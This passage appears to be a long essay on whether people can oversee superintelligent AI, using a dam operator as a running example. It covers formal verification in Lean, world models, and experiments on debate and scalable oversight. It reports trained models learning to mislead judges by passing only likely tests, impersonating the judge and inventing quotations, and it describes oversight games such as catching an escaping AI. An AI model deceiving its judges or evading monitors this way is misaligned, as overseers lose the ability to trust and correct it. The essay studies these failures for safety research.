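He then considers systems that rewrite themselves. Under his assumptions, no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A second AI could supervise the first, but if it also rewrites itself, people face the same question about the supervisor. He also proves that if a verifier inspects only finitely many inputs at each stage, some system will pass every inspection while misbehaving on other inputs.

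This last proof gives the misbehaving system a large advantage, because the system is designed using the list of inputs that the verifier will inspect. An auditor who chose inputs at random after the system was finalized would soon catch one that misbehaved on most inputs, although she could miss one that rarely misbehaved. Gumbau Mezquita also overstates his case when he argues that debate can't escape his dilemma, in which an overseer is either too weak to detect violations or too powerful to be certified. A judge in a debate has to settle only one claim, not certify everything the system will ever do. Interactive proofs already let a weak verifier settle a precise claim made by an arbitrarily powerful prover that may lie.

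The standard reply to all these theorems is that people don't need a method that verifies every system. They can build a system they can verify and reject the rest, as Christiano suggested for programs that halt. For example, a checker could accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. It would reject many good programs, but it would never accept one that runs forever. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, the checker lacks completeness but has the other two properties.

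Engineers could do the same with a reservoir's gate controller. If its program were a table with one gate setting for each combination of 1,000 water levels and 100 inflow rates, a computer could check all 100,000 entries against a limit on how fast the water level may fall. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his results don't show that any particular system is unsafe.

But it is unclear whether a superintelligence could be a system of this kind. Nobody could write one as a table, and nobody has a precise definition of "safe" to check it against. Yudkowsky argues that, with current methods, developers have no general way to give a trained system particular inner properties or to verify that it has them. This is a stronger reason for concern than the theorems because it is about the systems people build, but better research could produce such methods.

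### The premises that the hopeful positions must defeat

The sceptics can reach their conclusion without any of the impossibility theorems. They need four premises to be true of the same important decision:

1. The decision depends on something that people can't test adequately before they act, even with certificates, experiments and help from other AI systems.
2. People can't get a truthful account of it from the system in terms they understand, either because its concepts don't translate or because training can't reliably produce an honest reporter.
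3. The system's record on cases that people can check is not a good enough guide to this case.
4. People can't avoid relying on the system, either by waiting or by using a more limited one that they can verify.

Defenders of checking have to refute the first premise, defenders of translation the second, and defenders of a tested record the third. Refuting any one of these premises, or the fourth, would be enough to defeat the argument for that decision. The search argument supports the first three, so all three would be weaker if judges could improve as fast as the systems they judge.

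## Whether a machine-checked proof delivers the truth a decision needs

The dam operator would be in a much stronger position if the system's warning came with a proof that her own computer could check. She wouldn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. But she would still have to know exactly what it proved, and whether that was what she needed to know before opening the gates.

### How Lean checks a proof

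In Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and the statement it proves describes what the program must produce. For example, a proof that A implies B is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks that every part of the finished proof produces what the next part needs. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how many failed attempts came first.

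The kernel can check that 2 + 2 = 4 just by unfolding definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. By the second rule, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0. By the first rule, 2 + 0 is 2, so 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4.

Longer proofs apply earlier theorems. Suppose one theorem is that the dam's upstream face will hold if the water drops by less than 30 centimetres a day. To apply it to a gate schedule, someone must give the kernel a proof that the schedule keeps the drop below 30 centimetres every day. The kernel rejects a proof that covers only most days. People skip many such steps when they write proofs for each other, so formal proofs tend to be longer. The ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, a blog on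 theoretical computer science, 2026).

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told The Peterman Post that people can check their proofs and get "absolute assurance they are correct". That assurance depends on the axioms, the checker and the statement being proved.

Axioms are the assumptions from which a proof starts. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but a file can add others. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns of a related shortcut, the placeholder "sorry", which lets an author build on a step without proving it. Both are easy to catch because a Lean command lists everything a theorem assumes.

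The checker could have a bug. Lean has had bugs, as the Hindustan Times reported, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a mistake.

The statement is harder to check, because the kernel cannot check whether it matches what people meant. A *specification* is a precise statement, often in a formal language, of what a proof must establish or a system must guarantee. Even a short one can be easy to get wrong. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has a value for every complex number except 1. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, gives the function an arbitrary value at 1. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis therefore leaves out 1, along with the negative even numbers, where the function is known to be zero. It states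 that every other zero has real part 1/2. If the arbitrary value had been zero and the formal statement had not left out 1, it would have been false even if the hypothesis was true.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. He published a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he conceded in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

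The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct, and explained how the proof met four criteria. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their announcement in full.

They began with the statement. Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already reported on that formal statement in a 2025 paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Other people had therefore fixed the statement before the proof existed, which is important because someone who writes both can choose a statement that is easier to prove.

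The communities also had to confirm that the code proved this statement and not a similar one, since an author could have changed the meaning of a term somewhere in the 17 million lines. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, then compared it with his theorem using two independent tools. Lean's own tool for this takes one file with the trusted statement and no finished proof, another with the same theorem and a proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Users in Lean community (2025) discussions had recommended separate statement files because they give everyone a clear target.

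Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof. Several checkers then accepted it. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered with them. This precaution would matter even more if the proof came from a superintelligence that wanted to deceive its readers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Those proofs assume that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians generally believe but can't prove without assuming something stronger.

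Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Con-leche took about 3 minutes and another checker, nanoda, about 28. A third, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the files but accepted them after he raised the limit. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which can help expose a badly written specification. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that on 22 November his recheck of the complete raw proof with Lean's official kernel was still running, although the joint statement had already listed that kernel among the successful checkers.

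Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all these checkers had unnoticed bugs. A mistake in Mathlib's statement would also make the result misleading, but this is unlikely because enough experts have studied it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99 percent certain the proof was correct.

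The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalised version, which concerns a family of related functions that number theorists use to study primes. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

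Mathematicians can already use the result. For decades they have proved theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that a correct proof would confirm all of them immediately.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether a proof nobody can read through gives people mathematical knowledge. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had claimed to prove a century before. They showed that any map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. A computer spent about 1,200 hours checking the arrangements, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

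Tymoczko thought mathematicians had always expected proofs to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through one and see that it was right. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs but later says that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. Simon's reputation is so good that other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a form of proof. Tymoczko argued that relying on a computer is logically similar, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, as scientists know the results of experiments.

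Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. If he is right, computers extend people's ability to check proofs without changing what a proof is. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean. People then no longer had to trust programs written for that one theorem, because Coq's small general-purpose kernel had checked the whole argument.

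Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in one respect less surveyable than the original computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and left only the cases to the computer, whereas nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. But the Riemann proof has been checked much better, and mathematicians can use the Lean files to check it themselves. If Anthropic had only announced that Claude had verified the hypothesis, they would have had to take the result on trust, as the Martians did.

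Tymoczko's conclusion that a proof can give knowledge partly through experience would hardly matter to the dam operator, who already depends on gauges and surveys. She would care how likely the proof was to be wrong, and when people can state a claim exactly, several independent checkers make that probability very small.

### When the code and the paper prove different things

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can *blow up*, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. It published a paper for people to read and Lean code for computers to check, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they differ.

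One lemma in the paper concerns an operation that turns one smooth function into another. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the output using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. (A derivative measures how fast something changes, and further derivatives measure how fast those rates change.) The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it uses the first m + 5. To control 3 derivatives of the output, the paper needs 7 derivatives of the input and the code needs 8.

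Both arguments break the input into waves and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, a wave's contribution falls as the inverse cube of its frequency, and with five, as the inverse fourth power. In two dimensions, any inverse power above 2 gives a finite total, so both arguments can work. The paper's stronger bound may well be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming it is wrong, but Lean has checked only the weaker bound.

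They found a larger discrepancy between the paper and the code in a later step, which shows that two possible flows must be identical. The paper bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of the size of the difference between the flows. The bound in the code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the code proves it with a different argument.

Neither mismatch refutes the theorem. If its formal statement is right, the kernel has established that the equations can blow up. But an engineer who used the lemma from the paper in her own calculation would be relying on something Lean hadn't checked. Likewise, a valid proof of the dam system's warning wouldn't show that the readable explanation given with it was right.

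Bastounis and colleagues show such a mismatch in a much simpler example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore accepted a different proof from the faulty one it was supposed to check.

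An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can easily do this. Nothing requires it to preserve the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, it has to find another. Translating the code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to check that the translation matches both the code and the original paper. Human-led projects can avoid some of this trouble by planning in advance how the code will correspond to the paper. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers formalising the prime number theorem from a "blueprint", a map of every statement and how it depends on the others.

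AI can also help find mismatches. GPT-6 Astra identified both differences in the Navier-Stokes proof, taking about three minutes for each. Bastounis and colleagues say that checking such differences by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. But as with flaws in a plan, finding some mismatches doesn't show that none are left.

### Why faithful translation is hard in general

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical text faithfully. For example, a textbook might define n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, then define r as 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.

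The equation x + y = n, where x and y can be any whole numbers from 0 up, always has a solution, since x can be n and y can be 0. So there is no smallest n without a solution, and the textbook's r doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would set n to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and Lean would accept the algebra.

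A perfect translator would have to recognise every such case and refuse to translate it. For equations with enough unknowns, no program can do this, even with an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. The problem gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

Like other undecidability results, this one concerns a program that must work on every input. A practical translator could ask the author whether n exists, or translate the remark as "if there is such an n, then ...". Most specifications for dams don't depend on whether obscure equations have solutions. The theorem shows that Lean's acceptance can't guarantee a faithful translation, but it is little help in estimating how often translations go wrong in practice.

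Meta's experience is more worrying. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had used other AI systems to check the translations for faithfulness, but Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta claimed in its paper that the system had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, who examined the translation, reported that none of its statements was accurate. Another user found that in algebraic geometry, the system had succeeded only with results that were already in Mathlib. Experts could recognise these errors because they already knew what the textbook statements meant. If an AI system wrote the specification for a dam using concepts that no engineer understood, experts might be unable to find its mistakes.

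### From theorems to the ground under a dam

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. When they posted the paper, they hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs. Even if the certificate is correct, no river will ever reach infinite speed. The theorem is about the equations, which treat water as continuous and stop describing it accurately at the scale of molecules.

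A proof can guide decisions about the physical world only if it starts from a description of that world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general design for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a *world model* that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof could establish a limit on risk rather than complete safety, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

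A crude world model for the dam's gate controller might use the hydraulic gradient, which is the difference in water level across the dam divided by the length of the water's path through the soil underneath. When the gradient reaches about 1, seepage can start to carry sandy soil away. Suppose the specification requires a gradient below 0.5, the path is 50 metres long in the model, and the controller never lets the difference in water level exceed 20 metres. The gradient can then never exceed 20/50, or 0.4, and a verifier can easily prove that the controller meets its specification.

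But there may be an old bed of gravel under the dam that no borehole has hit. Water runs through gravel easily, so only 20 metres of fine soil hold the water back. The true gradient is then 20/20, or 1, and the soil begins to wash out. The proof is still valid, but if the operator relies on it, the town may flood.

The verifier could protect the operator by requiring a proof that holds for every path length the boreholes haven't ruled out. If the shortest possible path is 20 metres, the controller must keep the difference in water level below 10 metres. If the engineers can't rule out a path of 5 metres, the limit falls to 2.5 metres, and the valley loses most of its water. Assuming less about the ground makes the proof safer but leaves the operator with less water, and she can recover some of it only by drilling more boreholes.

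The specification can also be wrong. In Mathlib, any number divided by zero is zero. If a database records an unknown path length as 0, the calculated gradient there is also 0, and the least explored part of the dam appears safest.

Other errors come from leaving out something people care about. A specification that limits only the gradient would let the controller empty the reservoir overnight, which could make the upstream face slump. One that requires only that the dam never fail would let the controller save the dam by flooding the town. Engineers would probably notice both omissions, but they would find it harder to spot what was missing from a specification for a superintelligence, which might consider actions they had never thought of.

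### How far guarantees can reach

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticised hopes for guarantees of this kind. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, so people can get guarantees only about approximate models of the world, and often only for short periods. Many of the dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, depend on biology that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. He added that a certificate for a physical machine, unlike one for a theorem, would require someone to inspect the machine to confirm that it matched its description, and to keep inspecting it in case anyone changed it.

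Defenders of the approach, including Nora Ammann in a January 2025 reply to its critics, answer that it doesn't promise certainty about the world. Engineers already use imperfect models to design bridges and aircraft, and a proof at least makes clear which assumptions safety depends on. A world model also needs to describe only what matters for one task. A gate controller needs a model of water and soil but not of politics. This is a good answer for the controller, which can do only a few things, but it is less convincing for a system that gives advice on any subject, because its effects depend on what people do with the advice.

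Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would make verification much more useful in time. He seems to have been too pessimistic about writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark (who co-wrote the 2024 proposal) and colleagues tested whether AI models could write programs together with proofs that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in the verification language Dafny, but only 27 percent in Lean. A year later, Claude helped produce 17 million lines of valid Lean.

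World models and specifications have no equivalent of the kernel that could drive such fast progress. An AI system can try a proof thousands of times, and the kernel checks whether each attempt succeeds. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". No such test can confirm that a specification includes everything people care about, or that a model includes every bed of gravel. So as proofs become easier to produce, a growing share of the remaining risk will probably come from the model and the specification.

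Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed, is the largest public attempt to build all the parts. This £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency aims to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, and a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other systems' actions against them. It has also funded work on applying these methods in industry. Success in a few well-understood industries would support the defenders' case for limited tasks, but wouldn't show that the same approach works for a general adviser.

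Dalrymple's plan also allows for errors in the world model. While the AI system runs, monitors compare events with the model's predictions, and if the two disagree, a simpler backup takes over. Suppose the dam's model predicts between 2 and 4 litres of seepage a second and the gauges show 9. The backup could then start lowering the reservoir at a rate that engineers already know is safe. This would protect the town only if the gauges revealed the error early enough. At Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976, workers noticed a muddy leak at about 7:30 a.m., and the dam collapsed just before noon.

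## Whether a weaker judge can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

Most of the dam operator's questions can't be written as formal specifications, so she will often have to decide by listening to arguments. Suppose one AI system argues that the dam will fail and another that it will hold. According to the theorem behind debate, she will reach the right verdict if both systems argue as well as possible and she makes no mistake on the last small step. In practice, systems argue imperfectly and judges make mistakes, so researchers have run experiments to measure how often judges still reach the right answer.

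### The first experiments

Researchers at first mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two rounds of written argument did not significantly help people answer the questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters read the text but hid it from the human judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. The hidden text represented what a superintelligence might know and its judge might not.

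Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. The researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

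Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges who couldn't see the text were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent after reading a debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Both kinds of judge were also more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, which suggested that skill in arguing might favour the debater who is right.

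Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again using weaker AI models as judges, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's answer at random. But debate clearly helped judges do better than they did alone only on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

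*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that debate did well on the hidden texts partly because debaters found the right passage and showed it to the judge. It adds that an adviser who must defend an answer it doesn't believe is a weak baseline. Both points limit what the dam operator can learn from the early results, because she can already see the gauge readings but doesn't know what they mean, and no quotation will settle that for her.

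### People as judges

Newer experiments have tested people on subjects outside their expertise instead of hiding a text from them. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of rival statements about ten technologies that most people know little about. One pair was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. According to the first statement, the policy restricted an existing market, and according to the second, it only encouraged exploratory research. People who thought such aircraft had never existed tended to choose the second. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

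The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before reading a debate to 57.6 percent afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. Talking to a single adviser made no significant difference, with 51.3 percent right before the conversation and 48.8 percent after it. However, 57.6 percent isn't much better than guessing, and the judges who read debates happened to start about ten percentage points lower than those who talked to an adviser.

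Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate answers from the same judges. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for all judges in that comparison. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. If these results carry over to dams, the operator should have several engineers read the same debate and vote separately.

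A debater can also sway a judge without better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), one AI debater accused the true culprit in a short detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by making it longer, filling it with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or rearranging it so that an early piece of information would dominate.

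Across 369 judges, these rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary padding would probably have a smaller effect. About 30 percent of the judges could say which side had used a trick, and they chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges.

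Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each of their four stories always used the same order, so two of the stories may have been easier. Judges also explained their decisions, and those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. The dam operator might likewise do better to ask each system what she would find if she drilled, and pay less attention to how well it argues.

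A weaker judge will need some defence against unsound arguments, because AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a contest between AI and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI also out-persuaded elite competitive debaters. The conversations were about causes, not questions with known correct answers, so they don't show whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods. Someone who consults a single system also lacks the protection of a debate, where an equally skilled opponent can challenge its arguments.

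### Weaker models as judges

Developers who train a system on millions of answers can't ask a person to judge each one, so they would like to use a weaker AI model that they already trust. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. They also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The opposing arguments in the debates did not correct it, and its accuracy was 13 percent before the debates and 8 percent after them.

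AI judges on panels often followed the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up in 26 percent of cases, while one that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 18 percent. Requiring consensus reduced the panel's accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Panels that combined different models did better, and in such panels of seven, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones.

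Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as a critic by saying whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with a version of consultancy in which the adviser could argue for its own answer. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

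In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. If the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, for example, the judge worked through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. One of these judges checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

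Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Almost all of it came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal hardly changed the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a law, but their explanation fits the other results fairly well. A judge can test a claim about a program by working through it, but a judge reading about aviation policy can only weigh one assertion against another. Among the human judges of the detective stories, those who looked at physical evidence did best.

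### Arguments trained to win

The debaters in those experiments had no chance to learn from the judge's verdicts, but training would give them one. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made the models no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead people, but they had learned, for example, to write programs that passed the tests people were likely to try and failed others.

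An AI judge's approval can have the same effect. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues described earlier, a model won more votes while its accuracy fell. The model had learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

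The same researchers then trained the model to also act as a critic that wins the votes the solver loses. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between an unaided judge and perfect supervision. The lasting accuracy may be more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

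The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

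Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and reported a less hopeful result. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton's model was more capable but had harder problems, so it still had room to improve. The experiments differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

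Some of a judge's mistakes will still go uncaught, and Lechner and colleagues showed that they can multiply when systems learn from her verdicts. A word limit that protects a weak judge could also exclude the objection she needs, since 150 words may be too few to explain what is wrong with a superintelligence's account of a dam.

### When the gap widens

All these experiments used a judge only moderately weaker than the system it assessed. To estimate what happens over larger gaps, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. One game is debate, where the overseer is the judge. In the other three, villagers must identify a secret killer, a reviewer must spot a malicious function hidden in a program, and a monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping its company.

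The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points behind should win about one game in 11. Each model got separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They compared these ratings with the model's rating for general ability, which came from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

On one set of questions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading the judge. If that trend continued, a judge trained for the job might cope with extremely persuasive debaters. On another set, more capable models were not much better at either role. In the programming game, greater capability helped attackers more than reviewers, although it mainly made attackers better at writing malicious functions that worked, rather than at hiding them.

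Engels and colleagues used these results to study a chain of overseers, in which people first trust a weak model, use it to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a game favours overseers enough that one would win half the time against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability. Adding an overseer halfway up raises the chance of success to 58 percent, because each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but adding more of them eventually lowers the chance that they all do. Four steps of 100 points all succeed 52 percent of the time, and ten steps of 40 points only 31 percent.

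"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that a chain of overseers spanning 400 Elo points would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in the game with the secret killer, 10.0 percent in the malicious code game and 9.4 percent in the game with the escaping AI. The rates fall further as the system at the top gets stronger. Even the debate figure isn't reassuring, because picking one of two answers at random is right half the time. The games are crude, and the researchers note that writing a story about escaping is very different from doing it. Still, these results give no reason to trust a chain of overseers with a decision where one failure could flood a town.

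### An error that nobody can find

Better judges wouldn't solve every problem with debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described one that would remain, which they called the *obfuscated arguments* problem. In tests with human debaters and judges, they had found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose the first system claims that the dam is sound because each of the 1,000 sections of its foundation is sound. Its opponent has calculated that water is escaping somewhere, but the calculation is too long for the operator to follow and doesn't show which section leaks. The operator has time to drill only one borehole. If the opponent picks a section at random, the drill will find sound soil 999 times in 1,000, and the first system will seem to have won.

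In the seepage debate described earlier, the debaters could repeatedly halve the disputed calculation because each knew what the calculation showed at every moment. Here the opponent would have to say which 500 sections contain the leak, and it can't. The operator also can't simply accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could raise it against any long argument, including a sound one.

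Arithmetic provides a purer example. Quick tests can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater who doesn't know the factors could still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and assert that each range contains no factors. The opponent would know that at least one of these assertions was false, but to identify it, the opponent might have to factor the number, which could take longer than anyone can wait.

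In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. The first system, the *prover*, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The second, the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that smaller claim until they reach a question the judge can answer.

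At the dam, the estimator can tell that one section leaks but not which, so it gives each section a 99.9 percent chance of being sound and still concludes that the foundation as a whole is unsound. The prover can no longer win just because the error is hard to find. It now has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. If it can't locate the leak either, it will almost certainly pick a sound section, where the estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and gain almost nothing.

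If the prover knew where the leak was, it could challenge the 99.9 percent estimate for that section and win. The estimator therefore needs enough computing power to work out whatever the prover could know about the sections and adjust its estimates. Holland and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an honest debater can win with resources comparable to its dishonest opponent's, if certain *stability* assumptions hold.

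To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small doubts about every step. Suppose all 1,000 sections are sound, but a dishonest estimator gives each one a 99.9 percent chance of being sound. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all the sections are sound is only about 37 percent. The prover is right about the dam, but each estimate is again off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to challenge. Suppose instead that the prover relied on the majority finding of five independent surveys of the whole foundation, each 95 percent reliable. Lowering each survey's reliability by a tenth of a point would lower the majority's reliability by less than a hundredth of a point.

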